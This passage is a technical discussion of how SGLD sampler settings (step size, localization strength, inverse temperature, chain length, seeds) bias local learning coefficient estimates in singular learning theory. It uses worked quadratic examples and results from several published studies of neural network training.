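Because of this, the two studies' settings differ less in effect than in the ratio γ/nβ, which is 1 for Hoogland and colleagues and 0.0003 for Carroll and colleagues. A direction contributes half its true value at a curvature of 1 in the first study and at about 0.14 in the second, where the chain length sets the cutoff. In the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, γ is 100 and nβ is about 22, so a direction of curvature 1 contributes only 0.09 instead of 0.5.

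### Settings chosen by other means

Some studies first calibrate their settings on a different model whose true LLC is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used SGLD to estimate the Bayesian influence function, which measures how much each training example influences a model. Its preliminary sweep estimated the LLC of a deep linear network and kept the range of settings that gave a good match to the true value. The full sweep covered ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻², β from 10 to 10,000 and γ from 0.01 to 1 million, using the adaptive sampler RMSPropSGLD.

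To choose within those ranges, the study compared the influence estimates with the change in loss when one example is left out of training. The correlation between them was highest at β = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and γ = 5,000. It varied smoothly with the settings, so a small tuning error should reduce it only slightly. However, these settings were the best for predicting influence and may not be the best for estimating the LLC.

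At the other extreme, *Almost Bayesian* (2025) found basic values sufficient for its purposes. It used ε = 10⁻⁵, γ = 100 and a single chain of 400 draws with no burn-in, both for 50 copies of one image classifier and for 18 different architectures. The running time (step size times number of draws) is 0.004, which is so short that it keeps the chain closer to its starting point than γ = 100 does. A direction settles in such a chain only if nβh is well above 250.

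### Why a plateau is evidence of accurate sampling

If the loss is quadratic, the number of steps is fixed and w* is a true minimum, raising ε increases the estimate in three ways. The chain covers more distance, so directions that had not settled contribute more. Each step is coarser, which inflates the variance. Minibatch noise also has a larger effect. Since all three raise the estimate, they cannot cancel, so if the estimate stays flat over a wide range of ε, each must be nearly constant over that range. The coarse-step and minibatch errors can be nearly constant only if they are small.

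This argument fails at a checkpoint that isn't a minimum. There, a larger ε also carries the chain further downhill, which lowers the estimate and can offset the rise from directions that are still settling. A plateau at an early checkpoint is therefore weaker evidence than one at the end of training. Escape can hide a rise in the same way, although the loss traces will often show that the chain has escaped.

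Even a perfect plateau is evidence only that the chain has sampled its target accurately, not that γ and nβ define a useful target. In the earlier example with 1,000 sharp directions and a million weak ones, long enough chains would show a plateau at both γ = 1 and γ = 10, although the two estimates differ almost fourfold. Cai makes the same distinction by calling the localization radius a "scale index" and the total chain length a "consistency control".

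If a sweep includes the localization strength γ, choosing the setting with the clearest plateau tends to select a γ that is too large. A large γ makes every direction stiff, so they all settle quickly and the plateau is wide and easy to find. But it also removes the weak directions from the estimate, so a clear plateau can occur even when the target distribution is poor.

### Plateaus from chains that are all too short

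A sweep over ε can still miss directions along which SGLD has barely started to equilibrate. These directions contribute almost nothing to the estimate at any ε in the sweep, so the estimate can look flat even though it leaves them out.

The table shows this for a network with 200 directions of curvature 10, 200 of curvature 0.001, and a true coefficient of 200. The chains have the same form as those in the sweep by Carroll and colleagues, with 500 burn-in steps, 1,000 draws, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. The table's values come from the quadratic formulas.

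| ε | Sharp directions | Weak directions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| 0.00005 | 100.4 | 0.2 | 100.5 |
| 0.0001 | 100.8 | 0.3 | 101.1 |
| 0.0005 | 103.9 | 1.5 | 105.4 |
| 0.001 | 108.1 | 2.9 | 111.0 |
| Endless chain, tiny ε | 100.0 | 75.0 | 175.0 |

The estimate rises by only 5% as the step size ε increases tenfold, from 0.00005 to 0.0005. An accurate sample of the same target would give 175, but most people would call this range a plateau and report about 101. Making the chain ten times longer at ε = 0.0001 raises the estimate only to about 104, because the chain needs about 250,000 steps to settle in the weak directions.

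The burn-in length limits which directions a chain can settle in any such sweep. The chain is stable only if ε times the largest stiffness is below 4, and a direction of stiffness a has nearly settled after B burn-in steps only if εaB is above about 3. A stable chain can therefore settle only directions whose stiffness is at least 3/(4B) of the largest. That fraction is 1/667 for the 500 burn-in steps in the sweep and 1/3,333 for the 2,500 in the final runs. Changing ε or nβ can't improve on this limit, so including less stiff directions requires a longer burn-in or a sampler with a separate step size for each weight, such as the adaptive samplers Hitchcock and Hoogland tested.

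If the estimate stays flat over a tenfold range of ε, the network has few directions in the tenfold range of curvature that the chains are just beginning to resolve, but it may still have many directions with lower curvature.

The sweep chains were also shorter than the final ones. At the chosen settings, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.38 to the estimate in a sweep chain and 0.49 in a final chain, while a direction of curvature 0.1 contributes 0.07 and 0.19. If the transformers have many directions in this range, the final estimates are well above the plateau used to choose the settings. Repeating a few points of the sweep at the final chain length would show whether the plateau remains.

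A sweep over ε does detect the problem when no direction has settled. Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD to produce 49,588 estimates on synthetic bracket strings, with fixed settings for each component type. For a single attention head they set ε = 0.000025, nβ = 1.77 and γ = 0.012, and averaged over all 160 updates, including the nominal burn-in. In this chain, a direction settles only if its curvature is well above 141. For the full model, which used a smaller ε, the curvature must be well above 538.

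Below those curvatures, the weights are still spreading freely, and the estimate is roughly nβεT/4 times the trace of the Hessian, where T is the number of updates. Doubling ε would then double the estimate, so a short sweep would produce a rising line with no plateau. The estimates can still be useful for tracking one component through training, but they would measure its total curvature rather than its LLC.

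### Batch size and the size of the sampling dataset

Hoogland and colleagues varied the batch size on the regression transformer, using eight chains of 2,000 steps, and found that it had a negligible effect over the sizes they tried. The minibatch formula predicts this. With nβ = 67, ε = 0.0003, and curvature and gradient variance both equal to 1, minibatch noise raises a direction's contribution by 0.03% at a batch size of 1,024 and by 1% at 32. The result doesn't apply to runs with nβ in the thousands, because the error grows with the square of nβ at a fixed ε.

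They also varied the number of examples from which the sampler draws its batches. The estimates quickly converged to a constant as this number grew, so increasing it above some threshold had little effect. They checked this at a representative selection of checkpoints, not just the last one.

A nonzero gradient at w* can explain the threshold. Even if w* minimizes the loss over the whole data distribution, it won't exactly minimize the loss over N particular examples. For a direction whose curvature and gradient variance are both 1, the squared gradient on those examples is typically 1/N. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used, the earlier slope formula then gives an estimate that is too low by about 100/N of its value, which is 10% for 1,000 examples and 0.01% for the roughly one million they used. The shortfall would be larger with a higher nβ or weaker localization, so the threshold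 has to be measured again when those settings change.

A small dataset can also cap the LLC estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks that learn addition modulo a prime p and derives a coefficient of K(3p − 1)/2 for a network with K hidden units, which is about 80,900 for p = 53 and K = 1,024. But the study estimates the LLC from about 1,124 training examples with 53 outputs each. If the network fits them exactly, the loss is a sum of about 60,000 squared errors that are all zero at w*, so it can have at most about 60,000 curved directions. In the quadratic approximation, the estimate then can't exceed about 30,000, whatever the sampler settings.

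### Localization strength

The same study changed only the sampler settings on one trained network, and the estimates "varied by orders of magnitude". At several step sizes, the relationship between the localization strength γ and the estimate was log-linear. The study concluded that estimates are difficult to compare exactly with theoretical coefficients, and that they can be compared with each other only when the settings are held constant.

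If changing γ can shift the estimate by orders of magnitude, then for any theoretical value in a wide range, some γ will probably produce a matching estimate. Agreement with theory is therefore weak evidence when γ has been tuned freely. The study tests only whether the estimates grow linearly with p and K, which is a safer use of them.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explains the relationship by saying that the volume of parameter space the sampler explores grows exponentially as the localization weakens. But extra volume alone doesn't change the estimate. In a flat direction, the localization term contributes a factor of √(2π/γ) to the normalizing constant of the localized posterior, which grows as γ falls. The estimator depends on how the logarithm of that constant changes with nβ, and this factor doesn't contain nβ. The explanation therefore works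 only if the newly explored region also has a higher loss.

The ordinary quadratic formula offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between h_min and h_max, with D directions for every factor of e. Adding up the contributions gives:

λ̂ = (D/2) · log[ (nβh_max + γ) / (nβh_min + γ) ]

When γ lies well between nβh_min and nβh_max, the estimate is close to (D/2) log(nβh_max/γ), which is linear in log γ. Each tenfold increase in γ pushes another group of directions below the cutoff and lowers the estimate by about 1.15D. This decrease can occur even if the landscape doesn't change with distance from w*.

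The straight line alone can't produce a very large range, though. If the curvatures span six orders of magnitude, the estimate falls by a factor of about 19 as γ rises from nβh_min to nβh_max. Beyond that, it falls in proportion to 1/γ, which could account for the rest of the range. "Log-linear" can also mean a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. If the number of directions with curvature above h is instead proportional to h^(−s), with s between 0 and 1, the estimate is proportional to (nβ/γ)^s, which gives a straight line on that plot. The quadratic formula can therefore fit either kind of plot, so the shape of the line isn't enough to identify the cause.

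A more plausible version of the volume explanation is that a weaker pull would let the chain reach steeper slopes further from w*. The network squares its hidden units and multiplies them by output weights, so its squared error is a polynomial of degree six in the weights, and directions that are nearly flat at w* may become steep further out.

Repeating the γ sweep at nβ = 30, 300 and 3,000 and plotting all the estimates against γ/nβ would distinguish this version from the quadratic explanation, in which the estimate depends only on that ratio. If the curves coincide, the spread of curvatures at w* explains the relationship. At a fixed ratio, a larger nβ and γ keep the chain closer to w*, so curves that separate would show that the loss changes shape with distance. The chains would have to be long enough to settle and the leftover gradient close to zero, because short chains or a large gradient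 could also separate the curves. Full-dataset gradients would remove the minibatch noise and take little compute with about 1,124 examples.

The study already tracks the trace of the Hessian during training, which provides part of a second test. Under the quadratic formula, the estimate should approach nβ/(2γ) times this trace when γ is very large. Measuring the full distribution of curvatures would allow a stronger test, because the formula would then predict the whole curve with no adjustable constants.

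Chain length could also have shaped the curve. The study's standard runs have 700 steps at ε = 0.0001, which localizes them about as strongly as γ = 14 would. If the sweep used chains of that length, its curve at this ε should flatten for γ below about 14, and larger step sizes should give higher estimates in that range. The standard setting of γ = 5 is also in that range, so small changes to γ would have little effect on the study's main results.

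### Inverse temperature

Raising nβ has roughly the opposite effect to raising γ, because it brings more weakly curved directions into the estimate. In a sequence model, these directions often matter only for rare patterns. Suppose such a direction has curvature 1 at the positions where its pattern occurs, and the pattern occurs at one position in 1,000. Its curvature in the loss averaged over all positions is then 0.001. With γ = 1, this direction contributes 0.015 to a settled chain's estimate at nβ = 30 and 0.49 at nβ = 72,000.

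How the loss is averaged can have the same effect. Ji and colleagues count only the loss on closing brackets but divide by the total number of positions, so, as they note, the loss scales with the frequency of closing brackets. Halving that frequency changes the sampling in the same way as halving nβ. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) keeps Watanabe's β = 1/log n, so nβ grows with the dataset and estimates from larger datasets include rarer patterns.

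A sweep over nβ could in principle remove some of the bias. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends fitting a line to the estimates as a function of 1/log(nβ) and using its intercept. This works if the estimate depends on nβ only through multiplicity, since the error is then (k − 1)/log(nβ). It can fail when the localization pull also affects the estimate. For a single direction with h = 0.01 and γ = 1, the estimates at nβ = 10, 100 and 1,000 are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45. The fitted line has an intercept of 0.60 instead of the true 0.5, and its slope suggests a multiplicity of 2.3 instead of 1.

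The study also advises raising nβ before adding any pull, which would reduce this problem, but its experiments use a pull, with γ = 5 and nβ = 30.

### One setting for every run

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of transformers trained on between one and 32,768 tasks, and of one trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. They used the same settings for all of them and called this a compromise, because no single setting was likely to be best for every run but a consistent one would allow fair comparison. They accepted that some checkpoints might not have converged.

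Using the same ε, nβ, γ and chain length for every model is fair in one respect, because a direction of a given curvature then receives the same weight in every quadratic model. Tuning each model separately would have made the cutoff differ between models, so a difference between two estimates could have come from the tuning.

Using the same settings for every model can leave errors of very different sizes. The step size has to be small enough for the sharpest model in the family, which makes the chains too slow for models whose weak directions matter more. The least settled checkpoints come mainly from models trained on few tasks, which are important to the study's argument. Carroll and colleagues report that the LLC of the models that memorize their tasks rises with the number of tasks and eventually passes that of the models that learn a general method. If the losses of the least settled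 chains were still rising, the estimates for the smallest numbers of tasks are too low, and the true increase is less steep than it appears in the plot.

The same problem could help explain why their estimates for memorizing models stop rising above 32 tasks. This surprised them, and they suggest that these models may not have fully learned the memorizing solution. But the estimates would also level off if the additional complexity lay in weakly curved directions, because chains of this length would miss most of it. Running chains ten times as long on the final checkpoints for 16, 32, 64 and 128 tasks would test this. If the estimates for 64 and 128 tasks rose much more than those for 16 and 32, the sampler would be at least partly responsible for the levelling off.

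## Using one setting along a whole training run

The same compromise arises within a single training run. An LLC curve needs estimates at checkpoints throughout the run, most of which are not minima. The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, but the estimator returns a number for any weights. Even the last checkpoint may not be a minimum, because stochastic training doesn't guarantee reaching one exactly. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about networks trained to satisfy physical equations.

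The loss landscape also changes during training, so when all checkpoints share one setting, the sharpest checkpoint limits how large ε can be, and the one with the largest remaining gradient limits how weak the localization can be. If the largest curvature falls from 1,000 to 100 over training, then at nβ = 30 the quadratic stability limit on ε rises from 0.00013 to 0.0013. Using an ε that is stable for every checkpoint then makes the later chains about ten times as long as they would need to be with their own ε.

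Even with a fixed setting, the estimate can change when the LLC does not. At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, 1,000 directions of curvature 0.01 contribute 115 to the estimate. If training doubles their curvature, they contribute 188, although their true contribution to the LLC remains 500.

### Choosing the setting on a few checkpoints

Most studies tune on a few checkpoints and then keep one setting for the whole run. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure in detail. The paper estimates susceptibilities rather than LLCs. A susceptibility measures how much an average over the localized posterior (here, the average loss) changes when the data distribution shifts slightly. The sampler was RMSPropSGLD with the usual settings, so the tuning problem is the same.

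One of their transformers learned to generate percolating grids, which are random patterns of filled squares with a connected path from bottom to top. The other learned to predict the motion of 64 colliding particles. For each model, they swept ε, nβ and γ on logarithmic scales at several checkpoints and inspected the loss traces. They rejected a setting if the traces had large spikes, did not level off or had significant autocorrelation, or if independent chains levelled off at different losses. They kept adding values to the sweep until one setting sampled well at every selected checkpoint. When no values worked, they increased the number of steps and the batch size. They then ran the chosen setting at every checkpoint and inspected those traces too, which can catch a brief unstable period that the selected checkpoints missed.

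| Setting | Percolation model, 15 million parameters | Particle model, 433,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ε (before adaptation) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| nβ | 50 | 1,385 |
| γ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 256 | 128 |
| Steps per chain | 10,240 | 2,000 |
| Steps discarded | 9,728 | 1,800 |
| Chains | 12 | 16 |

This procedure doesn't use the susceptibilities, so it can't favour settings for giving an attractive curve. But Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically study how their results change with the settings, and healthy traces don't show which setting kept the chain local. In its standard form, RMSPropSGLD divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a small constant (0.001 here). It can therefore enlarge a step at most a thousandfold, so the running time for the percolation model was at most about 1. By the earlier rule, this means the chain length restrained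 the weights more than the nominal γ of 0.5 did.

The best evidence for their settings comes from outside the sampler. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make percolation easier to learn, and models retrained on data weighted towards sparse grids learned it faster. In the particle model, the susceptibility for the attention heads changed sign as the model learned to handle collisions, while the susceptibility for the whole model stayed flat. Both results support using the direction of an estimate made with fixed settings, but they don't test its size. The flat curve also shows that a model can learn something important without a visible change in a whole-model estimate.

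*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) instead sets γ where small changes in it don't affect the LLC estimate. This can mislead when the centre is on a slope. A smaller γ lowers the estimate because the chain slides further downhill, and a larger γ lowers it by restricting movement along the curved directions. The estimate peaks in between and is nearly constant around the peak. For example, with 200 directions of curvature 1, one direction with a constant gradient of 1, and nβ = 30, the estimate is 20 at γ = 30, 20.5 at γ = 36 and 20 at γ = 45, while the true coefficient of the curved directions is 100.

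### Strong localization and shared seeds

Hoogland and colleagues used strong localization to get stable estimates throughout training. The slope formula shows why this works. With their settings, a leftover gradient of length g in flat directions lowers the estimate by about 67g² for the regression transformer and 4.7g² for the two-layer language model.

But strong localization also brings the estimate closer to the trace of the Hessian. Hoogland and colleagues' comparison of the LLC estimate with the trace and the largest curvature of the regression transformer is therefore a useful check. Those two measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in the LLC curve. From about step 20,000 they fell while the LLC estimate was still rising, so the estimate was not just tracking them.

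However, this doesn't prove that the estimate detected higher-order degeneracy. At nβ = γ, a direction whose curvature grows from 100 to 200 adds 100 to the trace but only 0.002 to the LLC estimate. The two curves could therefore move in opposite directions even if the loss were exactly quadratic.

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each checkpoint's estimate to make their curves smoother. Every checkpoint then gets the same injected noise and, at a constant batch size, the same sequence of batches. When they used different seeds, the curve kept its overall shape but became noisier, though this was barely noticeable except towards the end of training.

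The quadratic case shows how much noise this removes. Suppose a direction has total stiffness a₁ at one checkpoint and a₂ at another, the pull is negligible, the steps are small and the chains are long. Sharing the injected noise multiplies the random error in the difference between the two estimates by:

|a₁ − a₂| / (a₁ + a₂)

If the stiffness changes by 10%, about 5% of the error remains. If it doubles, a third remains, and if it grows tenfold, 82% remains. The formula assumes that the direction stays the same, but in a real network the stiff directions also rotate during training, so less of the error cancels. Shared seeds therefore help most in comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints and least in comparisons between the beginning and end of training.

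Using the same random numbers at every checkpoint also doesn't make any single estimate more accurate. Neighbouring checkpoints share the random error, so a smooth stretch of the curve can be too high or too low throughout. Errors from the step size, minibatch gradients, localization and short chains also remain, because they don't depend on the particular random numbers.

The smoothness of a shared-seed curve is therefore a poor guide to its uncertainty. Running the same checkpoint with several seeds gives a better measure. For the regression transformer, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 4.2 over training. If the errors at two distant checkpoints no longer cancel, the two estimates can easily differ by about 6 by chance.

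### From a curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve. They smoothed the noisy LLC estimates with a Gaussian process and calculated the slope of the resulting curve against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary at each checkpoint where this slope was zero. The slope may never reach exactly zero where the curve levels off without changing direction, so they also accepted a local minimum of the slope's absolute value if it was below a set tolerance.

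The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time. Once the user has fixed these, the procedure needs no further judgement. Peaks and troughs are less sensitive to these choices than shoulders are. The slope at a peak is zero on either time axis, but changing the axis can move a shoulder or push it past the tolerance.

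The stages also recur across training runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained each kind of model five times, with different initial weights and batch orders. The language model's first four stages appeared in all five runs, but its last stage was subdivided in three. The regression transformer went through the same five stages every time, with little variation. Noise in one run's estimates would be unlikely to produce this agreement, but a sampler error that changes with the stage of training could, because it would recur in every run that used the same sampler settings.

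Measurements that don't use the sampler help address this objection. The language model learned common pairs of tokens during the first stage, which ended at step 900, and longer common sequences by step 6,500. By step 17,000 it had formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. These changes line up with the stages in the LLC curve. But researchers have matched such changes to the curve only after training, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Already knowing the events makes it easier to find a matching feature, and nobody has yet shown that the curve can predict a transition before it happens.

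### Why an estimate can be stable away from a minimum

Hoogland and colleagues found it surprising that the estimator works at checkpoints far from any minimum, since the chains could follow the loss downhill. They suggested that the sampler might effectively be using a different loss, one with a critical point at the current weights. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* develops this idea for models of text.

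The paper writes the probabilities of each continuation given each context as a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into patterns called modes. One mode in a large text dataset, for example, links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the next word "to". Each mode has a singular value that measures its strength. Removing the weak modes gives a simplified "effective" distribution, with its own loss. The main theorem says that LLC estimates made with the true loss and the effective loss are close if the model is insensitive to the removed modes in two ways:

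- **Gradient:** the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A everywhere the chains go.
- **Log-probability:** the two losses themselves differ by less than B there.

We expect A to be small because models tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones. Until a model has learned the coarse ones, its gradient for learning the fine ones may be small.

The proof runs two chains from the same centre with the same injected noise, one for each loss. At every step, the difference in gradients can push the chains apart by up to εnβA/2. The localization pull brings them back together, while curvature may drive them further apart. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the pull wins whenever γ is greater than nβM. With a constant step size, and leaving out small sampling terms, the two LLC estimates then differ by less than:

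nβQA / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB

where Q is the largest gradient of the loss in the region. The theorem also requires the step to be small enough and the minibatches to be large enough, which the paper calls a weakness because SGLD normally uses small batches.

The paper gives nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for recent experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B, so the largest curvature, M, has to be below 30. The paper reports finding no measurements of M for large transformers, but M was about 150 for a small trained image classifier. It suggests halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120.

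The theorem guarantees stability only when γ > nβM, and under that condition the estimate is well below the true LLC. Because γ exceeds nβh for every curvature h in the region, the quadratic formula gives each quadratic direction a contribution of less than 1/4 instead of 1/2. At nβ = 10 and γ = 300, a direction of curvature 1 contributes only 0.016.

The condition may be stricter than necessary. The proof treats all curvature as if it drove the chains apart, but upward curvature pulls them together. In the quadratic case, γ only has to exceed nβ times the strongest downward curvature. A proof that distinguished upward from downward curvature might cover more of the settings people use.

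The theorem doesn't fully explain the observation it is meant to explain, because it shows that the two losses give similar estimates but not that the checkpoint is a minimum of the effective loss. The paper argues only that the checkpoint is more plausibly a minimum of the effective loss than of the true loss, and says the question isn't completely resolved. It also gives no measured values of A and B for a transformer. With Q = 10, M = 20 and the Pythia settings, the bound is 10A + 20B, so it is informative only if both constants are small.

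In this account, the inverse temperature sets the resolution. Raising nβ increases the bound, so A and B must shrink to compensate, which means keeping more modes in the effective distribution. This agrees with the earlier quadratic example. A curve at low nβ could therefore miss a stage in which the model learns rare patterns, and repeating part of the curve at a higher nβ would test for this. The paper notes that studies of transformers have rarely examined the effect of β except when tuning the sampler.

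Changing the loss can remove the problem without explaining it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) replaces the training loss with the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. If the comparison is with the checkpoint's own predictions, the divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is always a minimum. The method therefore needs no localizing term. But the result measures how many nearby weights preserve the network's current behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than how many fit the training data equally well.

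### Measuring the variance of the loss

Cai takes another route, which keeps the training loss but doesn't need the reference loss L(w*). In the ideal case, the loss along a settled chain has variance λ/(nβ)², so Toru Imai proposed in 2019 to estimate λ as:

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[L(w)]

For a quadratic direction with no pull, this gives 1/2, as the usual estimator does. With a pull, the direction contributes r/2 to the mean-based estimate and r²/2 to the variance-based one, where r = nβh/(nβh + γ), so weak directions count for even less in the variance-based estimate.

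Minibatch noise raises the variance-based estimate, so Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) subtracts it. At each of M recorded states of the chain, the program evaluates the loss on N fresh batches. It stores their mean, L̄, and their variance, s². The estimate is:

SIVE = (nβ)² [ Var(L̄) − average of s²/N over the M states ]

Cai proves that the correction gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the true loss along any given path, even if the chain hasn't converged. The batches used to measure the loss must be independent of those used to update the weights. The correction does not fix errors in the path itself.

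Cai tested the estimators on the loss x² at nβ = 10,000, where the exact value for the finite-step chain was 0.554. The uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and SIVE gave 0.58. The usual mean-based estimator gave 11.0 when Cai used the lowest noisy loss on the chain as the reference, because the minimum of many noisy values is too low and nβ multiplies the error.

Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST for 100 epochs each, from different starting weights, and ran five chains at every epoch's checkpoint. Cai set the localization width, 1/√γ, to c times the typical weight size at that checkpoint. The table gives averages over the five networks at c = 1. Its three mean-based columns use the same chains and differ only in the reference loss.

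| Epoch | Checkpoint's own loss | Lowest loss on the same chain | Lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain | Uncorrected variance | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

In all five networks, SIVE fell by 86–88% to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28–39%. The uncorrected variance kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every network, because its minibatch noise fell by more than the corrected signal rose. Minibatch noise made up 55% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100.

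The noise was this large even though each draw's loss was computed on 32,768 examples. This is largely because nβ was high, and the estimator multiplies the variance by (nβ)². At nβ = 100, the same noise would add about 0.06 to the estimate at epoch 40 instead of 621.

The choice of reference loss changes the shape of the mean-based curve as well as its level. With the checkpoint's own loss as the reference, the curve rises over both intervals and is negative until about epoch 8. With the lowest loss on the chain or the final checkpoint's loss, it falls over both. Neither alternative is a good substitute for the loss at the bottom of the valley. At epoch 100, the lowest loss on the chain was about 0.028 above the checkpoint's own loss, so the chain never returned to its starting loss. The final-checkpoint reference subtracts the same amount at every epoch within a set of chains, so its curve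 follows the mean loss along the chains, which falls as the network improves.

### Repeating the curve at four scales

Cai repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with the localization half, twice and four times as wide.

| Width multiple c | SIVE, epoch 1 | SIVE, epoch 40 | SIVE, epoch 100 | Networks with a late rise | Noise share of variance, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 | 5 of 5 | 88.2% |
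| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | 5 of 5 | 77.5% |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | 5 of 5 | 67.2% |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | 4 of 5 | 62.5% |

The early fall appeared in all 20 combinations of network and width, and the later rise appeared in 19. The change from falling to rising is therefore reproducible for this kind of network. But the step size stayed the same as the width changed, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of localization from that of step-size error.

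It's less clear that the rise reflects a change in degeneracy. The gradients at the centres weren't zero, so Cai measured each one on the full dataset and subtracted the linear part of the loss before calculating the variance. Only 3 of the 20 combinations then showed a late rise. The subtraction doesn't cleanly isolate curvature, because the linear part and the remainder were strongly correlated along the chains. Still, the rise depends on how the two parts interact, and Cai doesn't interpret it as a change in the LLC.

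The localization rule could also contribute. Its width increases with the size of the weights, so if the weights grow during training, the pull weakens and the estimate rises. Interpolating between c = 1 and c = 2, a 19% increase in width would account for the whole average rise after epoch 40. At c = 0.5, a 6% increase would be enough. The weights grow by the same factor whichever c the sampler uses, so their growth alone can't explain the full rise in both cases. Cai's program records the width at every checkpoint, and a rerun with a fixed γ would show how much of the rise remains.

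### Level, order and turning points

The level of an LLC curve is its least trustworthy feature. At epoch 40, Cai's estimate changed thirteenfold across an eightfold range of localization widths, with the networks and nβ held fixed.

The order of two checkpoints is more robust, provided that the difference between their estimates exceeds the variation between sampler seeds and both checkpoints are close to minima. Hoogland and colleagues compared two versions of the loss for the regression transformer, one of which matched the theory's assumptions more closely. Both versions gave the same order of checkpoints, and only the final checkpoint's value differed noticeably. In Cai's experiment, the SIVE estimate was highest at epoch 1 and lowest at epoch 40 for all four widths.

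Early in training, though, even the order of the checkpoints can depend on the estimator. The usual estimator, which uses the checkpoint's own loss as the reference, gave its lowest estimate at epoch 1. Any slope left in the loss at the checkpoint lowers that estimate and raises SIVE, so the two should disagree while the slope is large. Both estimates are higher at epoch 100 than at epoch 40, which is better evidence for that order than either estimate alone.

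The evidence is strongest for turning points, especially clear peaks and troughs that recur across training runs and coincide with independently measured changes in the model. It is much weaker for shoulders and small late fluctuations. Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from possible further stages late in the language model's training because the estimates there were too noisy.

A turning point is more convincing if it also persists when γ or nβ is changed and when the chain is lengthened. For small models, it is practical to repeat the whole curve. Each curve for a single attention head took Hitchcock and Hoogland about 15 minutes on one specialized chip. The curve for the two-layer language model took Hoogland and colleagues around 200 GPU hours, so in that case it makes more sense to repeat only the checkpoints around the turn. Measuring the full-data gradient at those checkpoints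 takes little compute by comparison, and the user can then check with the slope formula whether a change in the leftover gradient could have produced the turn by itself.

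## Comparing models that need different settings

Keeping one setting is harder when the models differ in size, architecture or loss. Suppose the sharpest direction has curvature 10 in model A and 1,000 in model B, and both estimates use nβ = 30 and γ = 0.1. A step size of 0.001 works for model A but makes model B's chains diverge, so model B needs about 0.00001. If each model gets its own step size and every chain has 5,000 steps, a direction of curvature 0.1 contributes 0.48 to the estimate for model A and 0.07 to the estimate for model B. If both models use the smaller step size, the direction contributes 0.07 in each, which treats the models equally but misses most of what the estimates should count.

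### Which settings can differ

The step size, batch size and chain length can differ between models if every chain has converged. In the example, running model B's chain for 500,000 steps would raise its figure to 0.48.

If that takes too much compute, the next best choice is to give both models the same running time εT and discard the same fraction of each chain. On a quadratic loss with small steps, the spread of a chain depends on ε and T only through their product, so directions with the same curvature get the same weight in both models even if the chains haven't settled along them. Lau and colleagues retuned the sampler for each size class of deep linear network, but the running time varied only fivefold.

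Users who set nβ = m/log m, where m is the batch size, still have to hold nβ fixed when they change the batch size. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), which compares LLC estimates with a measure of degeneracy that takes less compute, uses this formula. If a larger model requires cutting the batch from 1,024 examples to 100 and nβ is allowed to fall with it, the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.01 drops from 0.30 to 0.09 at γ = 1.

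Changing γ or nβ changes the distribution that SGLD is meant to sample from, even when every chain converges. *Dead-Direction Signatures* chooses ε and γ separately for each task, so a difference between its estimates for two tasks could come partly from γ.

Conversely, chains with the same γ can have very different localization. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the settings for five experiments. Four use γ = 1, but their running times range from 0.02 to 2. By the earlier rule, the effective localization strength is 50 in the shortest of these, 5 in the next shortest and 1 in the two longest. The fifth experiment uses γ = 5 and also has an effective strength of 5.

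### One setting for every ResNet18

Lau and colleagues shared sampler settings across many ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images. They varied one training setting at a time, either the learning rate (0.005 to 0.2), the batch size (16 to 1,024) or the momentum (0 to 0.9), and trained each configuration with five random seeds. They calibrated the sampler once for each of these three sets of experiments and used the result at every checkpoint of every run in the set. All three sets used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and sampling batches of 2,048, with chains of 2,500 steps in the batch-size experiments and 3,000 in the other two sets. A few estimates failed, and the researchers removed them by hand.

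Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. In most runs the training loss reached zero, so it couldn't distinguish the networks on its own. Because the true coefficients are unknown, Lau and colleagues interpret only the relative values of the estimates, and only between models with a "shared context".

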